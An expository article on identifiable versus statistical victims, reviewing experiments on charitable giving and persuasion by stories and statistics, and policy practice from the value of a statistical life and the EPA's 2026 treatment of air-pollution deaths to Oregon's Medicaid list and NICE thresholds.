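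Moche and colleagues told other participants to think carefully and rationally before deciding, or to rate how much considerations such as the number of children ought to matter. The singularity effect disappeared. In Israel, the average offer to the single child fell by a statistically significant 18 shekels, while the average offer to the group rose by 13, which was not significant. In Sweden, the amounts did not change significantly, but fewer people were willing to donate to the single child, and about as many as before were willing to donate to the group. Only gifts to the single child clearly changed, as Small and colleagues also found when they taught people about the effect of identification.

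Moche and colleagues conclude that deliberation lowers giving overall, but their figures for the amounts offered do not support this very well. When the single child and the group are combined, deliberation made no significant difference to the average offer in either country. The increase for the group in Israel was nearly as large as the decrease for the single child, and 245 students were too few to show whether that increase was real.

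### Whether people suppress their feelings

Slovic argues that large numbers arouse little feeling to begin with. Cameron and Payne proposed instead that people expect a large group's needs to be expensive or overwhelming and stop themselves from feeling much. In a preliminary study with 61 students, those who read about eight children in the Darfur region of Sudan thought that helping would cost more than those who read about one. If people hold back their compassion to avoid this cost, how much they feel should depend on whether they expect to be asked for money.

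Cameron and Payne had 120 students read about one or eight children from Darfur, and told half of them that they would later have to say how much they would donate. Students who did not expect this question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect it felt slightly less for eight, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The interaction was significant, meaning that the effect of the number of children depended on whether students expected the question.

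Two more experiments measured feelings second by second, as students adjusted a scale for a minute while looking at the children. In one, with 60 students, only those who were good at controlling their emotions were less upset about larger groups. In the other, with 112 students, some were told to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever they felt. Those told to stay detached were less upset about eight children than about one, while the others showed no significant difference. This fits Cameron and Payne's account, but the account depends on a comparison among students who saw eight children, and there those told to stay detached were not significantly less upset than those told to let themselves feel.

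Hagman and colleagues repeated the first of the three experiments online with 1,177 Americans and found no sign of the interaction (p = 0.91). Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected to be asked for a donation. The number of children did not significantly affect how much of an imaginary $25 participants would give.

The study also gave reason to doubt that the method controlled what participants expected. A third of the participants who had read that a question about donations was coming said they had not expected it. More than half of those who had not read this expected the question anyway, probably because the material looked like a charity appeal. Hagman and colleagues therefore sorted participants by what they said they had expected, and still found no interaction. Those who expected a request for money in fact felt more compassion.

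Slovic and Västfjäll, who helped run this test, favor the explanation that competes with Cameron and Payne's. But if eight children arouse more compassion than one, there is no collapse in compassion for either theory to explain. Hagman and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on emotional control, so people may still suppress their feelings in some situations.

### Indifference to scale or falling concern

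When people see only one appeal, the evidence that they are indifferent to the number of victims is stronger than the evidence that they care less as the number rises. The strongest evidence for a fall in concern comes from the meta-analysis, which found a small average effect. Some of the experiments with students also found a fall, but the larger studies by Majumder's and Hagman's teams did not. Indifference is common even in studies that find no fall. For example, Christopher Hsee and colleagues found that people who saw a single appeal would give no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100.

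People who show this indifference may still think the number is important. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) describes an explanation that distinguishes how important a fact is from how easy it is to judge. Most people agree that the number of victims ought to matter, but without a comparison it is hard to tell whether four victims is many or few. Joint evaluation provides that comparison. Hsee's participants would pay twice as much for 200 bears as for 100 once they saw both. When Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between one sick child and the other seven in a group of eight, 69% chose the seven.

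Erlandsson's participants likewise preferred to save three patients rather than one when they had to choose. In experiments by Garinther and colleagues, people gave more to larger groups if they saw several appeals, either together or one after another. There are exceptions, such as one of the 2014 experiments by Västfjäll and colleagues, in which larger groups received less even when people evaluated them together.

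If people care about numbers when they can compare them, appeals that picture larger groups should raise more on a website that displays many appeals at once. Meier tested this with 64,024 projects on the fundraising site GoFundMe, using software to count the people in each project's main picture and adjusting for the project's category and description. Results were mixed across all projects. Among projects that pictured no more than twelve people, each additional person was associated with about $25 more in donations in most estimates, compared with an average of $4,390 raised per project. This increase seemed to shrink as the number of people pictured grew. None of Meier's 256 main estimates showed a significant decrease in donations from picturing more people.

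This evidence is more about pictures than about victims, because a family photograph may accompany an appeal for one sick child. Meier recommends showing the whole family in such cases. Larger families may also have more relatives and friends who donate. Visitors who follow a link from a friend may see only one project, though Meier tried to adjust for this by including how often people had shared each project. Still, the data show that fundraisers on such a site cannot safely rely on compassion fade as a guide.

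### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On September 2, 2015, a Syrian toddler named Alan Kurdi drowned while his family was trying to reach Greece, and newspapers around the world printed a photograph of his body on a Turkish beach. Slovic, Västfjäll and two colleagues later examined donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. In the week after the photograph appeared, the fund received more than a hundred times as many donations per day as in the week before. Donations fell over the following weeks.

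No experiment on the number of victims has produced a change nearly as large. But the number of Syrians in need was about the same throughout those weeks, so it cannot explain why donations rose or fell. The week before the photograph is also not a good test of how people respond to statistics, because many of the later donors had probably been paying little attention to the war.

News coverage can differ greatly between disasters, regardless of how people would feel if they knew about them. In 2004, when militias were killing people in Darfur on a vast scale, the Tyndall Report, which monitors American television, counted 18 minutes about the genocide on ABC's nightly news for the whole year, five on NBC's and three on CBS's. Many viewers who did nothing about Darfur would hardly have heard of the genocide, though some may have been numb to the number of deaths.

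## Experiments on stories and statistics in persuasion

The photograph of Alan Kurdi raised money for refugees, but journalists and campaigners who tell one person's story often have other aims, such as convincing people that a problem is common, getting them to hold somebody responsible for it or winning their support for a new law. The person in such a story is an exemplar, a single case that stands for a wider problem.

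Persuasion should therefore be judged differently from fundraising. A donation to Rokia helps her even if her life is unlike those of other children in Mali, but a voter who supports a law because of one person's story may be making a mistake if hardly anyone else has had the same experience. Changing people's beliefs may also leave their policy views unchanged. Someone can learn that poverty is widespread and still blame the poor for it, or blame the government and still oppose higher taxes.

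### Direct comparisons

Communication researchers distinguish narrative evidence, meaning stories or examples that support a conclusion, from statistical evidence. *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a speaker warning people about drug use in high schools. The speaker could describe Joan, who earned straight A's until she started using crack cocaine and was in jail within a year. Or the speaker could report that in a study of 2,000 students, 90% of those using drugs dropped a full grade point.

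Allen and Preiss (1997), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of narrative and statistical evidence using meta-analysis*, combined 15 investigations and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation of r = 0.101. The later paper by Allen and colleagues gives the average as 0.074. Even the higher figure amounts to a gap of only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the statistics would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the story about 56% of the time.

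*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) examined research on how health messages affect beliefs, attitudes and intentions to act. Statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The researchers suggested that beliefs and attitudes, like responses to statistics, depend mainly on thinking, while intentions depend more on feeling.

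Later results fit this explanation only partly. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies, nearly all about health, and found that stories had a stronger effect than other messages on both attitudes and intentions, with no clear difference for beliefs. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, also found a small advantage for stories, but only in audio and video. Printed stories had no significant effect. The largest of these analyses, Xu's (2022) *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, covered 65 experimental comparisons with 13,113 participants and found practically no difference between stories and statistics (r = 0.016, 95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045).

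Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories about environmental problems raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes varied, and was stronger when the figures were local.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations where the size is known. Positive numbers favor stories.

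| Meta-analysis | Subject | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Preiss | Mixed | – | – | – | −0.20 |
| Zebregs and colleagues | Health | Favors statistics | Favors statistics | Favors stories | – |
| Shen and colleagues | Health | – | – | – | 0.13 |
| Oschatz and Marker | Mostly health | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Xu | Mixed | – | – | – | 0.03 |
| Choi and colleagues | Environment | Favors stories (sense of risk) | Depends on circumstances | Favors stories | – |

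Stories fairly consistently influence intentions more than statistics do. For attitudes, the meta-analyses disagree about which works better, and the overall difference is probably close to zero. Another meta-analysis, of 61 papers, found a possible reason for the disagreement. Anecdotes had more influence when people were emotionally engaged because the threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild or fell on others. Sorting published studies in this way can produce false patterns, as it may have done for the identifiable victim effect. If the pattern is real, statistics should work better than stories for diffuse harms that affect each reader very little, even though writers may hope a story will make such dull subjects more persuasive.

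### Why stories seem so powerful

Stories owe much of their reputation for persuasiveness to experiments that compare them with no relevant message. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found correlations of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, and 0.19 for attitudes. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 63 comparisons between people who watched or listened to a drama and people who received no message or an unrelated one. The dramas shifted attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations and behavior by 0.21. These effects are much larger than the differences between stories and statistics, but statistics might also do well when compared with no message.

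Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons between a drama and a non-narrative message with the same content. The dramas did not do significantly better on any outcome. For attitudes, the confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 1.43 standard deviations, so these studies could not have detected even a fairly large advantage for either kind of message.

In most of these experiments, as in those on giving, researchers also recruit the audience, so the results don't show whether people would choose to watch or read the material themselves. The average effect of a drama was 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.11 in field experiments, and the field estimate was not clearly different from zero. The main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. A soap opera about contaminated water could reach millions of people who would never read a report on the subject.

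Political campaigns also need people to treat a problem as urgent, not just to have the right opinion about it. Only four of the studies collected by Rahmani and colleagues measured how important people thought an issue was. The average effect was positive, but far too uncertain to show that dramas make people think an issue is more important.

A campaigner can use both kinds of evidence. Allen and colleagues had 1,270 students read one of 15 messages, each in four versions of about the same length. Average agreement was 17.22 with no evidence, 17.32 with a story, 17.58 with statistics and 17.91 with both. The researchers had predicted this order, and they concluded that combining the two is best. But if the four groups were about equal in size, two averages would have to differ by about 0.8 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and even the gap between no evidence and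 both kinds was only 0.69. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that adding a statistic to a story did not noticeably reduce agreement. In the Rokia experiments, by contrast, people gave her less when her letter also included the figures on hunger.

### Exemplars and estimates of how common a problem is

Research on exemplification suggests that people's estimates of how common or serious a problem is tend to follow the individual cases in a report, even when the report also gives accurate figures. The communication researchers Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius did much to develop this research. In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same problem, but the cases differ. In a 1994 experiment by Rhonda Gibson and Zillmann, people who read a report about carjackings in which the victims died, an extreme outcome, judged carjacking to be a more serious national problem than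 those who read about ordinary cases.

Memory may be part of the reason. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that people recall stories more easily than statistics, which can bias their beliefs even when they have seen accurate figures. Suppose an article says that one in ten users of a medicine has side effects, then describes three users, two of whom became ill. A week later, a reader may remember the two sick people but not the one-in-ten figure.

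A case shows that a harm can happen, and it can show how one problem leads to another, which a rate cannot. But readers can learn almost nothing from it about how common the harm is, because the writer chose it. A journalist with a thousand letters from users of a medicine can find two alarming ones whether the true rate of harm is one in ten or one in five hundred.

Opponents of a policy can use individual stories too. *Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support* reports three online experiments with 901 people in Britain on how people respond to evidence about whether policies work, and its title states the main result. Almost any large program fails somebody, so critics can usually find a true story of failure even if the program works well on average.

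### Whom people blame

The main political objection to persuading with individual cases comes from *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar. He showed people television news reports on poverty that were either episodic, such as the troubles of one family, or thematic, such as trends in unemployment and welfare spending, and asked who was responsible for the problem. Viewers of episodic reports tended to blame individuals, sometimes including the poor themselves, while viewers of thematic reports tended to blame society. A campaign built on one victim's story could therefore win sympathy for the victim while weakening the argument for government action.

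Later experiments partly support Iyengar. In 2011, P. Sol Hart found that describing the general harm from climate change produced more support for government policies than describing a single case. In 2008, Kimberly Gross tested newspaper columns that argued against mandatory minimum prison sentences. The column about one prisoner aroused more emotion, but the column about the policy's general effects was more persuasive. Single cases may do better when they arouse intense emotion. In Lene Aarøe's 2011 experiment on a Danish immigration law, the single case was the stronger argument among people who reacted to it intensely, and the general argument was stronger among those who felt little. However, researchers can't randomly assign emotional reactions, and the people who felt strongly may have been more sympathetic to the story's message from the start.

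Blame also depends on whom a report describes as the victim. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, gave 2,941 Americans fictional news reports about sexual assault, domestic violence or a police officer who had shot an unarmed civilian. Some reports called one of the two people involved a victim, and others used the word for neither. Participants tended to support whoever had the label, even when it was the police officer. But the effect was reliable only among participants who quoted the victim language when asked which part of the report had influenced them most. Others paid more attention to the facts, or rejected the label. Each report included a second person whom readers could blame, but a diffuse harm often has no such person.

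Stories seem to persuade best when the opinion at stake is about the kind of person in the story. Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects of drama on prejudice than on other outcomes, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. According to Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*, personal stories led to lasting changes in attitudes in an experiment on conversations about immigration. In both cases, someone who comes to like the person in the story has already accepted most of the intended conclusion. By contrast, someone who feels sorry for a child with asthma still has to accept that traffic caused the illness and that a particular law would reduce it.

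### Stories about the reader's own life

If people care most about threats to themselves, a story could use the reader as its example. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI system that helps people write about their own lives after a policy has failed. The system asks for some personal details and writes an opening. The participant then continues the story and can accept short suggestions from the AI.

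The first experiment, on cuts to science funding, had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes writing a story that blamed a 14-month wait to see a specialist on cuts in grants for medical training. A second group read a story, used in earlier research, about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. A third used the system to write about something irrelevant, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colors.

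The second experiment repeated this design with 894 participants and a cyberattack on satellites. Its comparison story was a scenario from a NATO workshop about how such an attack would disrupt everyday life. In both experiments, participants answered questions about how close the risk felt, such as whether they could imagine its effects on them, and then about policy. The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about their own lives scored than the other groups, in standard deviations.

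| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the risk | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the risk | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing about their own lives made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but it clearly changed policy attitudes only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Participants who knew little about science funding became more supportive of it, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with those who read the story about the girl, while those who knew more hardly changed their minds.

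The explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed their questions between the experiments. The first experiment measured attitudes by asking only how much American science had benefited the participant and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. The second used seven questions, including whether participants would vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security. Better questions could explain some of the difference in results. The researchers measured everything immediately after the task, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

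Subtracting one row of the table from another shows that people who read only the story of the girl with cancer supported science funding slightly less than people who had written about celebrities or colors, by about 0.06 standard deviations. That difference is too small to mean anything, but there is no sign that the story of one child won support for the policy. Those who read only the NATO scenario were about 0.13 standard deviations above those who had written about unrelated topics.

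Participants' complaints show how personal stories can fail. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. It made the consequences concrete but gave skeptics a specific claim to reject. About 13% of the substantive complaints in that experiment came from people who became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a public question, a reaction close to what Iyengar would have predicted. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible.

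Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tried a similar idea with climate change and compared it with facts. They assigned American parents to read about two versions of 2050, one in which the world had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some parents read a formal report. Others read AI-written letters with the same content from an unnamed person living in 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, chose a picture, and read letters that appeared to come from that child as an adult.

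The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but they did not increase support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.01 points lower among parents who read letters from a stranger than among those who read the report, and 0.05 points lower among those who read letters from their own child. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 points. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated was three or four percentage points higher among parents who read letters. This difference was not statistically significant, but the true increase could be as high as nine or ten points. Letters from a parent's own child did no better than letters from a stranger.

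These results come from the 1,654 parents who opened both versions of the future, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. The researchers planned groups of equal size, but 659 of these parents were in the report group, compared with 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. The parents in the letter groups were therefore probably more selected than those in the report group. If they were also more interested in climate change, the comparison should have favored the letters, which makes the lack of an effect on policy support more convincing.

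Parents who read the letters also thought the good future was less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. People who thought that future more likely tended to support the policies more, so a loss of hope could have canceled out the gain in empathy. Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this analysis beforehand and treat its result as only suggestive.

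The two studies are compatible because they addressed different questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared stories about the participant with another story and with irrelevant writing, so their results do not show that any story is better than facts. Some of the effect on attitudes toward satellite security may have come from facts. More than a third of the participants' favorable comments were about discovering how much of daily life depends on satellites, and a short list of satellite-dependent services might have taught them the same thing. Climate change is also much more familiar than satellite security, so most parents probably had a settled opinion about it before they read anything.

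### Describing a diffuse harm

These experiments suggest that the best way to describe a diffuse harm depends on the purpose of the message. A charity that wants a gift for one child may raise less money if it adds statistics. But a writer who wants readers to understand a problem has little reason to leave statistics out, since they are about as persuasive as stories and combining the two seems to do no harm.

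The statistic should count people who suffered the same harm as the person in the story. Suppose polluted air gives 20,000 residents of a city a cough and kills ten. An article that opens with a man who died and then says the pollution has harmed 20,000 people contains no false statement, but many readers will think that thousands died. The article should say that ten people died and 20,000 had a cough.

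A typical case would be one of the 20,000. It will be less moving, so an editor may reject it. If the deaths are the main reason for concern, a writer can describe both a death and a cough and give the number for each. An extreme case on its own misleads readers about the usual harm, and research on exemplars suggests that giving the correct figure later will not fully correct that impression. It also lets opponents easily and truthfully reply that hardly anyone has suffered that badly.

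A further problem with statistical victims is that the man in the article may not be a victim of the pollution at all. In the earlier pollutant example, an honest article would say that he was one of 300 people who died of the disease and that about 200 deaths would have been expected without the pollution. A writer can avoid this problem by choosing someone who was certainly exposed and describing the risk that person lives with.

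The story also has to include the cause. Participants in the satellite experiment complained that their stories described the disruption without explaining how an attack had produced it or how policy could have prevented it. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite earlier research that found stories change social attitudes best when they stay connected to credible and typical causes. In practice, the story should trace the harm to a decision that somebody could have made differently. The writer should be able to document the details, because a reader who doubts one of them may dismiss the rest.

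When no single case is typical, a writer might combine several. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used AI to turn 2,480 comments about a plan to redraw school zones into 124 first-person stories. Each story merged several people's accounts and linked to the original comments. In an experiment, stories made mostly of experiences led to more respect and trust than stories made mostly of opinions, but they did not change participants' positions on diversity in education. Only 12% of users of the public website looked at the original comments, so writers need to state plainly in the text of a composite that its narrator is not a real person.

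## Public spending on statistical lives and on rescues

Officials who decide whether power plants must install filters have to weigh the deaths and coughing that pollution causes against the cost of the filters. Many governments do this by putting a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. When a particular person is trapped or dying, officials seldom begin with that calculation.

### The value of a statistical life

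Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $120 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $12 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $12 million. The same figure comes from one person's payment divided by the reduction in that person's risk:

$120 / 0.00001 = $12 million.

Wage studies are one of the two main ways economists estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. They look at the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If one job kills one more worker in 10,000 each year than another and pays $1,200 a year more for that risk, the implied value of a statistical life is $12 million. Researchers have to adjust for other differences between jobs, such as skill, comfort and location, and the method assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from.

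In surveys, researchers ask people what they would pay for, say, a safer car. People should pay about twice as much for twice the reduction in a small risk, but their answers usually rise by much less. The same insensitivity to scale appears in single appeals for polar bears. The resulting estimate therefore depends partly on the size of the risk reduction in the question.

The value of a statistical life is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. Someone who pays $120 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death could not pay $12 million to avoid certain death, and few people would accept $12 million to die. The figure also doesn't limit what a government may spend to save somebody already in danger. US agencies generally apply one average value to everyone so that a rule protecting rich people does not count for more.

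The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines recommend $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts then update. Britain's government uses a little over £2 million for each prevented death. Its figure is lower partly because incomes are lower and partly because it comes from a different kind of evidence, a survey of 167 people in the late 1990s.

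### How the EPA now treats deaths from air pollution

Preventing deaths from two pollutants, ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, at most 2.5 micrometers across), has provided most of the estimated benefits of all US federal regulations in recent decades, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute in Washington.

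In January 2026 the EPA wrote in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" (EPA, 2026). It said it would report changes in emissions instead until it had enough confidence in its models. The analysis still lists premature death among the effects of these pollutants, but it does not estimate how many deaths the rule will cause or prevent.

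The analysis does estimate the rule's effect on industry in dollars, a net saving of $34 million to $87 million over eight years at a 3% discount rate. On health, it reports that annual emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, will be 41 to 88 tons higher in 2027 and 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032. *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, an explainer from Harvard University's Salata Institute, points out that such totals are almost useless for judging health effects, which depend on how much pollution people breathe. When the EPA proposed tighter turbine standards in 2024, it estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

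The EPA also chose not to monetize health harms when it repealed tighter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants in February, according to an analysis by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026). In September the agency repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, a step that EPA (2026) said would save up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the lost health benefits of that repeal are worth more than double the agency's estimated cost savings. It also estimated that this and other completed and proposed rollbacks, including those for cars, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

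The EPA has not formally declared that these deaths are worth nothing, and officials can still consider them when making a decision. An agency spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health. But without a dollar figure, preventing these deaths adds nothing to the total in dollars, while the savings to industry are counted in full.

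The EPA mainly argues that its old estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. It calculated many of them by multiplying tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, although a ton does much more harm upwind of a city than in an empty region. The agency also thinks the effects of pollution are especially uncertain where the air already meets national standards. In the mercury case, according to an article in the National Law Review, it added the legal argument that benefits from pollutants outside a rule's statutory target should not drive the analysis.

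Resources for the Future replies that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades and that several scientific panels had reviewed its methods. The national standards are also policy choices, and most of the experts the EPA consulted saw no evidence of a level below which particles are harmless. The institute notes that the costs of regulation are also uncertain, but the agency still publishes them in dollars. This last point is the strongest. Uncertainty about the number of deaths justifies a wide range, and doubts about the average per ton justify detailed modeling of where pollution goes, but neither justifies publishing a dollar figure for the costs alone.

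The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025), a conservative research group, urged the EPA to stop using its estimates several months before the change. The group was commenting on the agency's analysis of the proposed power plant repeal, which still valued the health losses at $76 billion to $130 billion. It called the lives in that analysis "merely statistical constructs" and objected that nobody had performed post-mortem studies naming pollution as the cause of death.

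People who raise that objection are in effect asking for identified victims, which no estimate of excess deaths can provide. By the same standard, many of the deaths that smoking causes would not count either.

The group also argued that if 2,000 extra tons of particles cause 450 deaths, as the EPA's figures implied, then the 1.7 million tons emitted nationwide would kill 382,500 people a year, which it found absurd. But particles also form in the air from the sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides that power plants release, so dividing all the deaths by the directly emitted tons exaggerates how deadly each ton is.

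The group's argument about age is more serious. The median age of people who live longer because of cleaner air is about 80, and the group would value their deaths at $2 million each instead of $10.1 million. It then halves the total twice, once for doubts about causation and once for doubts about the effects of low concentrations. Together, these changes reduce the cost of the 450 deaths from $4.5 billion to $225 million. The two halvings are arbitrary, but dying a few months early is different from losing forty years of life. However, older people do not seem to value safety that much less. In a Canadian survey that Alan Krupnick and colleagues published in 2002, willingness to pay fell only after age 70, and then by about a third. The EPA tried a 37% discount for people over 70 in some analyses but dropped it in 2003 after protests over what opponents called the "senior death discount".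 Older Americans could see that the discount applied to them and object to it, even though nobody could name the people who would have died.

### The rule of rescue and Oregon's list

The American bioethicist Albert Jonsen introduced the phrase "rule of rescue" in *Bentham in a Box* (1986), an essay on how to assess medical technology. It refers to the duty people feel to save identifiable people in immediate danger at almost any cost. Jonsen compared artificial hearts and transplant teams to ropes thrown to drowning people, and asked whether this duty should limit cost-effectiveness analysis.

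In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ and bone marrow transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The money would have covered about 30 transplants over two years, but legislators preferred to use it to extend basic care to roughly 1,500 people. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukemia, died while his family was raising money for a transplant. His death drew national attention, but in January 1988 legislators declined to restore the funding.

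Oregon then tried to make such choices openly. A 1989 law promised Medicaid to everyone below the poverty line and required a commission to rank treatments by priority. The legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out. For its first draft, in 1990, the commission ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness. It divided each treatment's cost by its benefit, which it calculated by multiplying the improvement in health, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), by the number of years the improvement would last.

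David Hadorn, a physician and health policy researcher, published some of the figures in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). The last column follows from the others.

| Treatment | Benefit | Years | Cost | Cost per year of full health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a damaged tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 |
| Splint for a jaw disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | $123 |
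| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 |

The draft placed tooth capping just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman within hours, and jaw splints just above appendectomy. Critics and the commissioners found this unacceptable. Hadorn concluded that cost-effectiveness conflicted with the rule of rescue. The problem was partly poor data on costs and benefits, and partly that people compared one tooth with one woman's life, when the money for her operation would cap about 105 teeth. Someone who accepted the arithmetic could still object to adding up small benefits in this way and think that no number of teeth outweighs a life.

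The commission started again, sorting treatments into 17 categories and ranking these by their value to patients and society. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first. The commission then moved some items by hand. Cost mattered much less in the new list of 709 items, released in 1991, and appendectomy rose to near the top. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992 because it thought the measure of benefit discriminated against disabled people, but it approved a revised version the next year.

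Oregon's revised list contained no identified people, although it is often cited as a victory for identified victims. Every entry was a condition and a treatment, so the commissioners were responding to how severe the condition was and what medicine could do about it. Intensive care for babies born weighing less than 500 grams was near the bottom because hardly any of them survived at the time. If the danger of death alone had determined the ranking, their care would have been near the top. The legislature did not reverse its decision for Coby Howard, the one identified patient in the story.

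### Britain's NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service in England should fund. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to one year in full health. For most of its history it usually approved treatments that cost less than a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the government announced that the threshold would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 from April 2026, as part of an agreement with the United States on drug prices.

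In 2006, NICE asked a panel of ordinary citizens about the rule of rescue, and most wanted an exception for some desperate cases, but NICE declined to adopt the rule. In its 2008 guidelines on social value judgments, NICE acknowledged a powerful impulse to help an identifiable person whose life is in danger, but noted that money spent this way is not available for other people's care.

Those other people are statistical victims. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service produced one QALY for about every extra £13,000 it spent. If that still holds, when the service pays £35,000 for one QALY from a new drug, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs. Those patients may have waited longer for a scan or had less time with a nurse.

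NICE does make exceptions, and some resemble parts of the rule of rescue. From 2009 it accepted about £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extended the lives of people expected to die within two years. In 2022 it replaced this policy with a weight for severity, which depends on how much future health people with the condition will lose. Each QALY counts as 1.2 if the loss is large and 1.7 if it is very large. For example, a drug that adds half a QALY for an extra £28,000 costs £56,000 per QALY. For the most severe conditions, the half counts as 0.85, so the cost falls to about £33,000 per QALY and the drug could be approved. For very rare and serious diseases, a separate program has a limit of £100,000 per QALY, which can rise to £300,000 if the treatment brings exceptionally large benefits.

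All of these exceptions apply to groups of patients, most of whom NICE does not know individually and some of whom are not yet ill. If NICE rejects a drug, a doctor can request it for one patient, but has to show that the patient differs medically from others with the same condition, and publicity about the case does not count. The program for rare diseases comes closest to favoring identified people, because there may be only a few dozen patients and their families often speak to the committee. But companies also need higher prices to develop drugs for so few patients, so the program's higher limit is not clear evidence of sympathy.

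British rules value statistical people more highly than patients in one respect. When other departments assess a safety measure, Treasury guidance sets the value of a QALY at £70,000, twice the top of NICE's ordinary range. The figures differ because the Treasury's is an estimate of what people would pay for better health, while NICE works within a health budget that Parliament has already fixed.

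### What rescue and prevention cost

If governments favored identified people, we would expect them to accept a higher cost per life for rescue than for prevention. The broadest comparisons do not show this. Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected figures for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995). The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, which protects people who are among the hardest to identify.

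Medicine includes vaccines as well as emergency surgery, so this is not a direct test of rescue. *Does Preventive Care Save Money?* (2008), by Joshua Cohen and colleagues, comes closer. It compared 279 cost-effectiveness estimates for preventive care with 1,221 for treating existing illness. The two distributions were very similar, and each included some measures that were very good value and some that were very poor value. However, both collections consist mainly of estimates of what a measure would cost, and governments may never have funded some of the measures.

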